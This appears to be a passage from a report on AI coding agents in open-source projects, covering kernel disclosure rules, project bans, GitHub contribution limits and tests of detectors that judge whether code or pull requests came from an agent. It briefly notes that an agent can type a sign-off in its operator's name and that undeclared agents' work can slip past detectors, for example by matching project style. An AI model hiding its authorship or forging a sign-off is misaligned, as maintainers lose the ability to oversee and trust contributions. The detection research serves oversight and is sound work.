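The kernel has kept its rule that a human answers for every patch. Contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. AI agents may not add this line, and the person who does takes responsibility for reviewing the code and for its licensing. Under the kernel's guidance, AI assistants that look for bugs should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, state what they couldn't test, and leave a human to send the result.

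These rules establish who is responsible, but they don't prevent an agent from working alone. Like the author field, a sign-off is plain text, so an agent can type one in its operator's name. Even a genuine sign-off shows only that someone accepted responsibility, and they may not have read the code.

Some projects therefore also ask contributors to understand what they submit. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, requires this for generated code, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). Apache DataFusion's guidelines state, and Lamb repeats, that maintainers can work with an AI model themselves, so a contributor who only passes their comments to one adds nothing. Reviewers can test understanding by asking questions, but Lamb's experience of apparently unedited AI replies shows that contributors can pass those to a model too.

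A ban is the strictest rule for contributors and the hardest to check. NetBSD, an operating system, has refused AI-generated code since 2024, and the computer maker System76 has banned AI content in its COSMIC desktop, according to iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). iXBT adds that NetBSD has raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000, but the total doesn't show whether people gave because of the ban or whether the ban works. Codeberg, a non-profit code host, has gone further than a single project can by changing its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models, according to Raskin and colleagues.

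Maintainers can enforce a ban on agents only if a contributor admits to using one or if they act on suspicion. A ban also gives contributors a strong reason to hide an agent, so a project with no declared agents may still receive work from undeclared ones.

### Closing projects to outsiders

Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing software tldraw, closed it to all outside pull requests in early 2026. According to Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, he asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. His reasoning applies even to good contributions, because an outsider's working patch saves him little if he can generate one himself.

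The Ghostty terminal project still accepted outside contributions but began to punish people who submitted bad AI-generated code. Danjou reports that its policy is to ban the sender permanently and add their name to a public list that other projects can use. Sharing the list makes a ban matter more to someone with a reputation, but it does less against an operator with spare accounts and can spread one project's mistake to others.

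DataFusion responded to a flood of pull requests by capping how many each contributor may have open. Maintainers can apply the cap without judging whether a contributor used AI. It also limits enthusiastic beginners, but only until maintainers have dealt with their earlier pull requests.

### GitHub's controls

GitHub has added several settings that let projects impose such limits without their own bots. In February 2026, GitHub announced that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have write access (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it introduced a cap on open pull requests from people without write access. Each project's maintainers set the cap, according to *Document concurrent PR limit for non-collaborators* (moraesc, 2026), a proposed addition to GitHub's help pages.

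At the end of June, GitHub extended the same control to issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). With the control on, people without write access can't open issues by any route, including through Copilot. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) describes this as a response to maintainers' reactions to the earlier controls.

Turning off pull requests also hides a project's existing ones, so outside researchers can't read their descriptions, branch names or reviews. The pull requests reappear if the project turns the feature back on, according to GitHub's *Disabling pull requests*. If the projects with the most AI slop are the most likely to use this setting, later studies will miss some of the clearest cases.

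A cap on open pull requests doesn't limit the total an account can send. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, the median unmerged slop pull request was closed after six and a half hours. If maintainers closed every pull request at that pace, an account with a cap of three could still send about eleven a day. The cap works best where maintainers are slow to respond, because old pull requests then block new ones.

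There is little evidence on how well any of these limits work. A project that closes to outsiders will receive fewer pull requests, but the drop doesn't show how many useful ones it has lost. The closest thing to a trial is curl's July pause, which may only have postponed the reports.

### How often contributors disclose, and where

The Linux Foundation survey implies that most contributors mention AI use at least sometimes. The kernel's figures suggest much lower compliance with a formal rule, and only 13.9% of people who submitted slop pull requests disclosed AI use at the outset. These results are compatible because a person who mentioned AI once in ten contributions could truthfully say they sometimes disclose it, and people who disclose may be more willing to answer a survey about AI.

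Contributors also disclose AI use in forms that a search for a standard line would miss. Linux Stans reports that in October Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, put an experimental set of patches in his public repository. He wrote in the description that Claude Code had written the code, the tests and the first draft of the text under his direction. This is far more informative than "Assisted-by: LLM", but a program that counts agents would have to recognise the disclosure in ordinary prose.

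### The argument over mandatory disclosure

The most practical argument for disclosure is that it helps reviewers decide how to read a patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, gave this reason in July when Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed removing the rule. He said he didn't care which product the line named, as long as he could tell from it that someone had used a language model. He wanted the project to get more people to comply, but by October he supported removing the rule.

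Disclosure can also help people trace problems later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that without disclosure lines, nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI-generated code caused a serious defect. The US Copyright Office protects only the human-made parts of a work and expects applicants to identify the AI-generated parts. The post also argues that if nobody can separate the two in Linux, nobody can enforce its licence, the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source code.

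The copyright argument goes too far. Linux contains decades of code that people wrote before AI tools existed, and the missing "Assisted-by" lines don't affect the record of who wrote that code. The lines never showed which parts of a patch came from the AI, so keeping them wouldn't have produced the account that the Copyright Office asks for. The point about defects is stronger, but at most a small minority of AI-assisted patches were tagged, so a comparison of defect rates would already have been unreliable.

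Layton objected that many people ignored the rule, that the line gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the kernel project wanted the information. Calling every tool "LLM" dealt with the advertising, but enforcement was harder. In another July message on the kernel's mailing list, a developer wrote that people can deny using AI when a maintainer challenges them, and that even many obvious signs of AI use aren't proof.

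Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, replied in October that even an unenforced rule can be useful because it tells people what the project expects. The kernel has always had contributors who ignore its rules, and its maintainers have always rejected their work. He also feared that without a stated rule, contributors would resent a maintainer who asked about AI. Torvalds answered that people should understand their code whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers. But Pinchart had asked for disclosure, which doesn't forbid any tool, so the comparison doesn't address his argument. Torvalds had made a better argument in January, when he said that people who send slop don't label it.

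The case against the rule is stronger if contributors are penalized for honesty. Some kernel contributors who knew about the line left it out partly because they feared a backlash, and Torvalds thought many were ashamed of using the tools. They had some reason to worry, since declaring AI use had brought extra scrutiny at curl and elsewhere. Maintainers may have good reasons for that scrutiny, but if it falls only on people who declare, and nobody can catch the rest, each contributor does better by keeping quiet.

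### The effect on the public record

Suppose 100 contributors to a project use agents and 50 of them say so. The project then starts reviewing declared AI work last, and 40 of the 50 stop mentioning it. The number of declared users falls from 50 to 10, but AI use stays the same. Researchers who treat unmarked contributions as human would then misclassify 90 agent users instead of 50.

The kernel's changes could mislead researchers in a similar way, by making it look as if developers had stopped using AI. A search of commit messages for names such as "Claude" would have found fewer after July, when the standard line became "Assisted-by: LLM". A search for the line itself will probably show a steep fall after October.

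Maintainers' own AI tools also make authorship harder to determine. Hackaday reports that the kernel project has a review bot called Sashiko, and that the maintainer Jakub Kicinski announced a budget for using Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages. A handwritten patch could therefore have AI-written text in its commit message, and a classifier that correctly flagged that text might still misidentify the contributor as an AI agent.

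Limits based on accounts avoid these problems because they don't depend on whether a contributor uses AI. They mostly stop operators in a hurry. An organisation that patiently used established accounts would meet Lamb's conditions for priority, and caps would hardly limit it, since 200 accounts with two open pull requests each would give it 400 open at once. Maintainers who came to trust some of those accounts might give them write access, and GitHub's limits on outsiders would no longer apply to those accounts.

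## Tests of classifiers that judge authorship from the code alone

If contributors don't say whether they used an agent, the code itself might show it. Researchers have built many classifiers, also called detectors, that estimate from a piece of code whether a person or an AI wrote it. In published tests, some are right about 99% of the time and others do worse than guessing. Much of the difference comes from how closely the test code resembles the code the detector was trained on.

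### Two ways to recognise AI-written code

One method measures how predictable the code is. A language model writes one token (a word, symbol or fragment of a word) at a time, usually choosing one with a high probability, so its output tends to be more predictable than a person's. A detector runs a file through a language model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. If the probabilities are unusually high, the detector labels the file AI-written.

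*CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this method. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and compares the original's score with those of the changed copies. Binoculars compares scores from two related models. People can apply either one to a new kind of code without first collecting examples labelled "human" or "AI".

The other method trains a classifier on code labelled as human or AI. In the simplest versions, researchers choose features, such as the length of names or the depth of nested blocks, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each one. Larger versions start from a model already trained on a great deal of code, such as CodeBERT, and adjust it to separate the two groups. Either kind learns whatever separates the groups in its training data, which may have little to do with authorship. If all the AI examples were in Python and all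 the human ones in Java, a classifier could label every example correctly by recognising Python.

Both methods get less evidence from code than from prose. Suppose the date library needs to check for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. Most programmers would write this test as one line in nearly the same form, and so would an AI model, so the line is highly predictable whoever wrote it. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, note that detectors based on predictability perform worse on source code because its syntax is regular.

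Projects reduce the variety further with shared naming conventions and with formatters, which standardize spacing and line breaks. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of indentation and the share of blank lines were among their classifier's most useful features. If a project runs a formatter on every change, much of this difference in layout between human and AI code would disappear before a reviewer saw the code.

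Early detectors did badly. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) found that tools made for prose performed poorly on code. GPTSniffer, a version of CodeBERT trained to recognise ChatGPT's code, did not generalise well to other programming languages, tasks or AI models.

### AICD Bench: human or AI

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, present what they describe as the largest and most comprehensive test of these detectors. It contains about 2 million code samples in nine programming languages, and the AI-written ones come from 77 models. Detectors have three tasks:

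- decide whether a person or an AI wrote a sample
- name the family of AI models that wrote it
- sort samples into human code, AI code, a mixture of the two, and AI code meant to pass as human

The human-or-AI task tests detectors under distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on. The 500,000 training samples were Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithmic puzzles like those in programming competitions. The million test samples also included other languages, research code and general-purpose software. Someone looking for undeclared agents across a code host would face a similar shift, because no training set covers every kind of project there.

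Orel and colleagues scored the detectors by macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier's F1 score is low if either its precision or its recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. When batteries were rare, the parcel scanner had a precision of 15% and a recall of 90%, which gives an F1 of 0.26 for parcels with batteries. Its F1 for harmless parcels is 0.97, so its macro-F1 is 0.62, although it was right about 95% of the parcels.

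On this measure, multiplied by 100, all the trained detectors scored below random guessing:

| Method | Macro-F1 on the human-or-AI task |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to reason step by step | 62.31 |
| Gemma 3 27B, asked for a direct answer | 58.45 |
| Random guessing | 45.73 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, based on predictability | 44.99 |
| Always choosing the commoner class | 43.83 |
| Best of nine simpler trained classifiers | 43.05 |
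| Best of six trained neural networks | 34.13 |
| Six of the nine simpler classifiers | 18.02 |

Six classifiers have exactly the same score, almost certainly because each gave every sample the label of the rarer class. A classifier that gives every sample the same label has an F1 of zero for the other class, so if the class it chooses makes up a share *p* of the test, its macro-F1 is *p* ÷ (1 + *p*). Always choosing the more common class scores 43.83, which implies that this class makes up about 78% of the test. Always choosing the rarer class, with the other 22%, would score 18.0.

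The label they gave was probably "AI". Orel and colleagues found some human-written samples that every detector got wrong, but no AI-written ones. If even one detector had labelled everything human, it would have been right about every human-written sample. Human code would then be the 78%, and the neural networks' low scores would mean that they, too, wrongly labelled much of it as AI-written.

If six of the detectors labelled everything "AI", no AI sample could have got past all of them, however badly the others did. The one-sided errors would then not support Orel and colleagues' view that detectors recognise AI code effectively. The result for human code is more informative. When the researchers read the human samples that every detector had misclassified, they found no consistent AI-like traits, such as wordy comments, repetitive patterns or unusual names. They concluded that humans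 had written these samples, but that the code differed from the human code in the training data. The programmers could hardly have foreseen that a detector would label their code "AI".

The detectors that scored below random guessing may still have learned something. They may have classified so much unfamiliar code as AI-written that a different cut-off would have recovered some of their accuracy. But choosing that cut-off would require labelled examples of the unfamiliar code, which someone searching a code host may not have.

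Detector performance depended more on the code's purpose than on its language. Averaged over detectors, macro-F1 was 0.63 for puzzle solutions in the three training languages and 0.42 for puzzle solutions in new languages. For other kinds of software, it was 0.20 in the training languages and 0.21 in new ones. The neural networks had learned to rely on features of competition code, such as a standard template that begins "class Solution". On unfamiliar code, explanatory comments often led them to mislabel human work as AI-written, and research code tends to have many comments.

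The two highest scores came from general-purpose language models that had no training on the benchmark and so couldn't learn patterns specific to it. Orel and colleagues tested them on only 5% of the data, chosen to keep the same mix of labels, languages and kinds of software. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score from 57.15 to 62.31 but lowered Gemma's from 58.45 to 54.94. Even 62.31 is much too low to justify accusing anyone of undeclared AI use.

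Orel and colleagues didn't try to get the best possible score from each detector, so better-tuned ones might do less badly. Their benchmark also excluded very short, very long and unusually complex code, which people write a lot of, so real projects may be harder than the test.

### Mixed authorship and the identity of the model

Hybrid code is human-written code that an AI has completed or rewritten. It is probably common in agents' contributions, because agents usually edit existing files. On the four-label task, the best detector, a neural network called ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 61.65, compared with 20.34 for random guessing. This task was easier in one way, because the training data covered all nine languages and half the test samples came from the same sources as the training data.

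ModernBERT labelled 58.1% of the hybrid samples as fully AI-generated and recognised only 39.1% as hybrid. Most of these errors were on a collection of human programs that the AI model Llama 3.3 70B had rewritten. "AI-generated" is a reasonable description of such code, so the 58.1% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined the two categories.

ModernBERT seldom missed AI involvement, labelling just 2.2% of the hybrid samples and 2.8% of the fully AI-generated ones as human. But it wrongly labelled 23.3% of the human samples as involving some AI. A project that screened contributions with it would wrongly suspect nearly one in four purely human contributions, even if the detector performed as well there as in the test.

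Identifying which family of models wrote the code was harder. With 12 possible answers, including "human", ModernBERT's macro-F1 was 32.84, compared with 5.69 for random guessing. It correctly classified 80.7% of the code from OpenAI's models but only 17.9% of Gemini's and 7.0% of DeepSeek's. It classified 47.6% of the code from StarCoder, a model trained largely on open-source human code, as human. Across all the detectors, average macro-F1 fell from 14.9 on code from models in the training data to 4.6 on code from other models in the same families.

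These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to trace an organisation's private model by its code. The classifier can only label code as human or as the work of one of a fixed set of model families, so it would mislabel code from a wholly new model.

A classifier can score high accuracy on mostly human-written code by labelling almost everything human. Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier to identify the source of code in a dataset that was 88.4% human-written. It reached 88.4% accuracy this way, but its macro-F1 was 0.086. When they gave more weight to the rarer classes, macro-F1 rose to 0.345 and accuracy fell to 78.7%.

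### Why other tests report higher scores

Nirob and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.971 for a classifier that used hand-picked features and 0.965 for one that used CodeBERT. They trained both on 500,000 samples and tested them on 100,000 from the same benchmark, which is mostly Python. The test shows that detectors can work on code like their training data, but not whether they work on other code.

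Chauhan and Nur tested a detector in SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition whose human-or-AI task closely resembles the one in AICD Bench. The detector's macro-F1 was 0.993 on the validation samples and 0.845 on the final test, which included five new languages and two new kinds of software. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the competition provided 500,000 samples for training, 100,000 for validation and 500,000 for the final test. These sizes suggest that Nirob and colleagues used the training and validation samples.

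Their 0.845 is far above any score in AICD Bench, partly because they prepared for the shift. They trained the detector to classify code the same way when placeholders replaced all the names and values, so that it would depend less on vocabulary. They also inserted stray text into some training samples, because they knew that a third of the test samples would mix code with other text. Someone who deploys a detector on real projects won't know in advance how the code will differ from the training data.

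The share of human code also differed between the tests. It was about half in Chauhan and Nur's test, judging by their results for each class, and apparently 78% in AICD Bench. Chauhan and Nur's detector still recognised only 76% of the human code and flagged the rest as AI-written, which is why they call human review essential before any decision with consequences. Better systems may exist, since Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) report in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that the best entries in the competition scored well above their own.

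*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast within a single dataset, DroidCollection, which has 1.06 million code samples in seven programming languages, with AI code from 43 models. A detector trained on the whole mixture had an F1 of about 0.99, weighted by class size. The same kind of detector scored between 0.47 and 0.76 when trained on one type of software and tested on another. A change of programming language lowered scores less, to between 0.67 and 0.97.

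Broad training data therefore helps a great deal. But DroidCollection's test samples came from the same sources and AI models as its training samples, so the 0.99 score doesn't show how well the detector would work on models or projects outside the collection.

CodeMirage has about 210,000 code samples in ten programming languages, including code from ten AI models. Guo and colleagues took human-written files from a collection made by May 2022, summarised each file, and asked each model to write code of similar length from the summary. They tested ten detectors, and the ones they made by fine-tuning a neural network did best. In the most favourable setting, they trained a separate detector for each language and each AI model, and tested it on code from that model.

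Scores fell when the test code came from a different model. Orel and colleagues note in AICD Bench that the best detectors in CodeMirage still had F1 scores above 0.80 on unseen models, and suggest the test may already be too easy. Such scores are also less impressive than they look, because if half the samples are AI-written, a program that labels everything "AI" has an F1 of 0.67 for the AI class (50% precision and 100% recall).

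| Source | How the test code differed from the training code | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nirob and colleagues | same benchmark | 0.97 |
| Orel and colleagues, DroidCollection | same sources and AI models | 0.99 |
| Orel and colleagues, DroidCollection | another type of software | 0.47–0.76 |
| Chauhan and Nur | same benchmark | 0.993 |
| Chauhan and Nur | new languages and types of software | 0.845 |
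| Orel and colleagues, AICD Bench | new languages and types of software | 0.43 or less |

The studies average F1 in different ways, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The AICD Bench row gives the highest score among its trained detectors.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much AI code the detectors found when they could wrongly flag no more than 10% or 1% of human files. Every detector found far less of it under those limits, and the researchers judged all the detectors impractical. A detector needs such limits when most of the code it examines is written by humans.

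The errors also show that the same clue can suggest AI authorship in one dataset and human authorship in another. Chauhan and Nur describe a short human-written function that their detector flagged as AI, in their view because it was concise and had no comments. They also describe a GPT-4 function that passed as human because it had many comments. In AICD Bench, by contrast, comments pushed neural networks towards "AI". Deliberate disguise also weakens code classifiers in general, although training on disguised samples recovers much of the lost performance.

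### A detector applied to 1,000 real repositories

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, used a detector to estimate how much AI-written code the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub contain. Among files that changed between January 2022 and mid-2025, the share it labelled as AI-written ranged from 25.42% for Java to 45.43% for TypeScript.

These figures depend entirely on the detector's labels. Wang and colleagues built the detector by combining five existing tools for identifying AI-written text. If the most precise tool gave more than 90% confidence that an AI had written a file, they accepted that result. Otherwise, they used a weighted average of all five. They tested the detector on equal numbers of human and AI files. The human files were from 2008 to 2010, before AI models could have written them, and 11 recent AI models wrote the others.

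The combined detector had a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI files, this means it flagged about 29% of the human files. At the same error rate, it would have labelled about 29% of the files in the 1,000 projects as AI-written even if people had written all of them. The figures for Java and for C (27.33%) are below that level, so they are not evidence of any AI-written code.

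The detector's error rate on the real projects may differ from its rate in the test, because human code has changed since 2010. TypeScript, which had the highest figure, didn't exist until 2012 and was not among the test's ten languages. Its high figure could mean that developers use AI more in TypeScript, as Wang and colleagues believe, or that the detector misclassifies human code as AI output more often in that language.

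The results over time are also hard to believe. Wang and colleagues put AI's share of contributions at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, about 55% in 2023 and 2024, and 65% in 2025. But ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, and coding agents spread mainly in 2025. Guo and colleagues treated files from before May 2022 as human-written, whereas this detector would attribute most contributions from early 2022 to AI. A detector with a high false positive rate would produce high, fairly steady estimates like these however much developers used AI.

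Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their main findings depend on the detector's accuracy, and that no widely accepted, precise tool exists for detecting AI-written code in real projects. But they chose not to analyse the detector's errors in detail, and their summary describes the method as high-precision. Their conclusions about security flaws in AI-written code also depend on the detector's labels. Counts of declared agents don't have this weakness, because they rely on names that agents left in the record.

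### Newer models and agents' real changes

Most of the AI models in these tests are old by 2026 standards. CodeMirage used models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0. DroidCollection left out Claude 3.7 and other reasoning models because they cost too much to run. AICD Bench added reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but the examples it names also date from 2025 or earlier. Published tests on code from models released in 2026 are hard to find, so it is uncertain how well detectors would do on that code.

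Newer models might be easier or harder to recognise. In CodeMirage, GPT-4o mini's code was the easiest to detect, and a new model with a strong style could also be easy to detect once researchers had trained a classifier on its output. But classifiers scored lower on models they hadn't been trained on, which suggests that they would need examples from each new release, and an organisation that kept its model private wouldn't supply any.

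Code known to be written without AI is also becoming harder to collect. DroidCollection includes human samples from after AI coding tools became popular, and its creators acknowledge that AI may have helped write some of them. Files from before 2022 avoid this problem, but a classifier trained on them and on new AI code may partly learn to tell old code from new. It would then tend to mistake a person's up-to-date code for an AI's.

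The samples also differ from what agents send to public projects. Most are complete functions, files or puzzle solutions, and in CodeMirage the AI wrote each file from a summary. An agent working in an existing project can match the style of the surrounding files, so its additions could look more like the project's own code than a benchmark sample would.

Small changes also give classifiers less evidence. When Chauhan and Nur cut their samples from 512 tokens to 64, only a few lines, macro-F1 on familiar code fell from 0.993 to 0.946. They didn't report this test on unfamiliar code, where the longer samples had already scored much lower. In older projects, the median commit without a detected agent added 10 lines. AICD Bench excludes code shorter than six lines.

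Researchers have begun to build datasets for judging the authorship of individual lines of code, such as *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026). Other detectors use commit messages and pull request descriptions instead of the code, since these may contain much more of an agent's own writing than a ten-line change.

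## Tests of detectors that use commit and pull-request behaviour

Commit messages, pull request descriptions and the size of changes can form a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern typical of one agent. Classifiers that use these fingerprints are good at telling known agents apart, and fairly good at separating agents' work from people's when a test contains equal amounts of each. In a realistic mixture, most of the commits they flag show no other sign of an agent. The classifiers also do worse on some agents that were missing from their training data.

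### Bots before coding agents

Bots updated dependencies and posted test results on GitHub long before coding agents existed, and researchers learned to recognise them by their repetition. Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020), in *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, labelled 5,000 accounts by reading their comments with the account names hidden, and identified 527 as bots. Their classifier counted each account's comments and the number of distinct patterns the comments followed. A person who comments 50 times usually writes many different things, while a bot may fill in the same two templates. On accounts it hadn't seen, the classifier had an F1 of 0.98, weighted by class size.

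The researchers left out 78 "mixed" accounts, whose owners used tools to generate some of their comments. A developer who runs a coding agent through their own account most resembles this group.

The detector in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (Dey, Mousavi and colleagues, 2020) uses the author's name, signs of a template in the commit messages, and the files and projects the author changes. Its median AUC was 0.90. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

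Dey, Mockus and colleagues found that commit times were not important predictors of whether an account was a bot, although Khosravani and Mockus list predictable schedules among the marks of older bots. Of 454 bots with more than 1,000 commits each, 36% committed at roughly the same hours as people, typically because they were reacting to what people did.

The detector also raised false alarms despite its high AUC. The researchers ran it on 10,000 randomly chosen author identities without "bot" in the name, and it flagged 1,167. Two researchers inspected 100 of the flagged identities and judged at least nine to be mostly automated. If the true number is about nine, more than 90% of the flags were wrong, because bots were rare in the sample.

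Such a detector has even fewer signals for identifying a coding agent, which can commit under a person's name, write a new message for each change and edit whatever files the task requires. The detector has to rely on subtler patterns in the agent's behaviour.

### Telling five known agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested whether five agents have recognisable habits. It used 33,580 pull requests from AIDev's more popular projects and measured 41 features of each, such as commit message length, description layout, how changes were spread across files and the hour the pull request was opened. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, weighted by class size.

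Codex opened 64.9% of the pull requests, so its results dominate that average. The classifier found 99% of Codex's pull requests but only 57% of Claude Code's, and it mistook 137 of Claude Code's 458 for Devin's. It relied most on commit messages. The share of commits with a message longer than one line accounted for 44.7% of feature importance, a measure of how much the classifier relied on each feature. Features of the code itself ranked much lower.

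All 33,580 pull requests in Ghaleb's study came from declared agents. His classifier has to name one of five agents even when a person wrote the pull request, so the study can't measure how often it would mistake human work for an agent's. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the classifier to flag likely AI-generated work and enforce their policies. His results show that known agents differ from one another, but he didn't test whether undeclared agent work can be distinguished from human work.

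The training and test pull requests could also come from the same projects. If a project used only Codex, the classifier could label its pull requests correctly by learning the project's habits rather than Codex's.

Later that year, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) addressed several of these problems with a new detector. Ghaleb removed co-author trailers, links to agents' sessions, standard template text and mentions of the tools' names, then computed all the features from what was left. This overturned his January conclusion that Codex wrote detailed commit messages, which he had drawn because multi-line messages seemed to be its main signature. Codex's messages are very short, with a median of 35 characters. Feature importance doesn't show whether an agent scores high or low on a feature, and Codex scored low on this one.

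The trailers had also been mistaken for writing style, because a trailer takes up its own lines and so turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. The average share of multi-line messages was 84% for Devin and 55% for Copilot with trailers, and 28% and 2% without them. The January classifier had therefore learned partly from agents' declarations.

This table shows how well both detectors recognised each agent. The last two columns come from a version of AgenTag that read only descriptions and commit messages.

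| Agent | Pull requests | Recall in January | F1 with identifiers | F1 without identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 99% | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 98% | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 96% | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 83% | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 57% | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Most of the agents can still be recognised when they don't name themselves. Claude Code is the exception, partly because AIDev identifies its pull requests by their trailer, so a detector that can read the trailer already has the label. Even the score of 0.446 may be too high, because the detector was again trained on other pull requests from the same projects. When Ghaleb kept training and test projects separate, macro-F1 over the five agents fell from 0.805 to 0.738.

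### Agents and people in pull requests

Ghaleb also added AIDev's sample of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. In a test with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, AgenTag had an F1 of 0.89 with all its information, 0.85 with only titles and descriptions, and 0.65 with only the code.

AIDev's human sample came from projects with more than 500 stars and its agent sample from projects with more than 100, so the detector might have learned to recognise popular projects. When both samples came from projects with more than 500 stars, F1 was 0.86. It was 0.81 in the strictest check, which used only titles and descriptions from projects containing both human and agent work, and kept the test projects out of the training data.

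That is much better than chance, but if the errors fell equally on both groups, the detector would wrongly flag about 19% of human pull requests. A project that received 100 pull requests a month, 10 of them from agents, would then get about 8 correct flags and 17 false ones.

### Agent work in the human group

Of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human because a person's account had opened them, 334 (5.0%) named an AI agent in their text, for example in a co-author trailer, a "Generated with" line or a link to an agent's session. Ghaleb counted only identifiers specific to AI tools, because people also use ordinary co-author lines to credit each other, and including those lines would have roughly tripled the figure.

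The 5.0% is a minimum, since it leaves out everyone who removed the identifiers. To look for the rest, he scored the human group with a detector that had no access to identifiers. It gave 693 pull requests (10.5%) a probability above 0.5 of being an agent's, and 87 a probability above 0.9. Of those 87, 39.1% named an agent, nearly eight times the rate in the whole group, so the detector had evidently learned something real about agents' style. How many of the others involved agents is unknown, because the detector was trained on the same "human" labels it was checking.

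When agent work is mislabelled as human, a detector trained on it learns to call some agent work human. In testing, a correct flag on such work counts as a mistake, which makes the detector's precision look worse than it is. Other research on AIDev has the same problem with its human baselines. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, call the code they study "agent-attributed" because its label comes from the pull request's metadata and doesn't prove who wrote it.

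Careful labelling can't always settle whether a person or an agent wrote a pull request. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, so they would be labelled human in a dataset built on signatures.

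### Commits in unfamiliar projects

Horikawa and colleagues tested detection on single commits, under conditions closer to real use. They chose 1,226 projects that had at least 100 stars, had at least one pull request by an agent, and had been active since before AI assistants. They collected 7,837,946 commits from three 15-month periods, the last running from June 2025 to August 2026. Almost all the projects had human commits from before coding agents, so they could see how people's habits had changed.

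The researchers treated a commit as an agent's if it came from the account of Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Jules, or if its message had Claude's co-author trailer. After they removed known bots, they counted the remaining commits without a sign of AI help as human. They left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits. The last period had 169,761 agent commits, 83% of them from Claude Code, and about 2.65 million human ones.

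The researchers then removed the signatures and trained several detectors. They tested each one only on projects absent from its training data, and kept agents' share of the commits at its real level, 5.9%. One detector, TF-IDF, weighed each word by how often it appears in a commit and how rare it is elsewhere. Another used XGBoost on 32 features of the message and the change.

| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
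|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, message and code changes | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% | about 6% |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% | about 7% |
| TF-IDF, code changes only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% | about 14% |
| XGBoost, 32 features | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% | about 13% |

The false positive rates can be calculated from agents' share of the commits, the precision and the recall. The most precise detector flagged about 240,000 of the 2.7 million test commits. About 80,000 of these were from agents, half of all agent commits in the test set, and the other 160,000 were labelled human. Some of the commits labelled human may be undeclared agent work, which would make the real precision higher. Horikawa and colleagues say only that the labels could bias the results in an unknown direction.

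A stricter cut-off barely helped. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, and these made up only about one in twenty of all the agents' commits.

The same detectors can look much better on other measures. The most precise one had an F1 of 0.919 when weighted by class size, the kind of average Ghaleb reported, but a detector that labelled every commit human would score about 0.912.

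The researchers also gave a newer general-purpose model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, 16 labelled examples and asked it to judge 2,000 agent commits and 2,000 human ones. It found 79% of the agent commits, but at agents' real share of commits, only 14.3% of those it flagged would be by agents. Its AUC of 0.802 was about the same as the trained detectors' on that sample.

### Long messages

Most of the signal comes from the length of the commit message. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. Removing the features that describe the message lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of features hardly changed it. A detector that used only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the one with 32 features.

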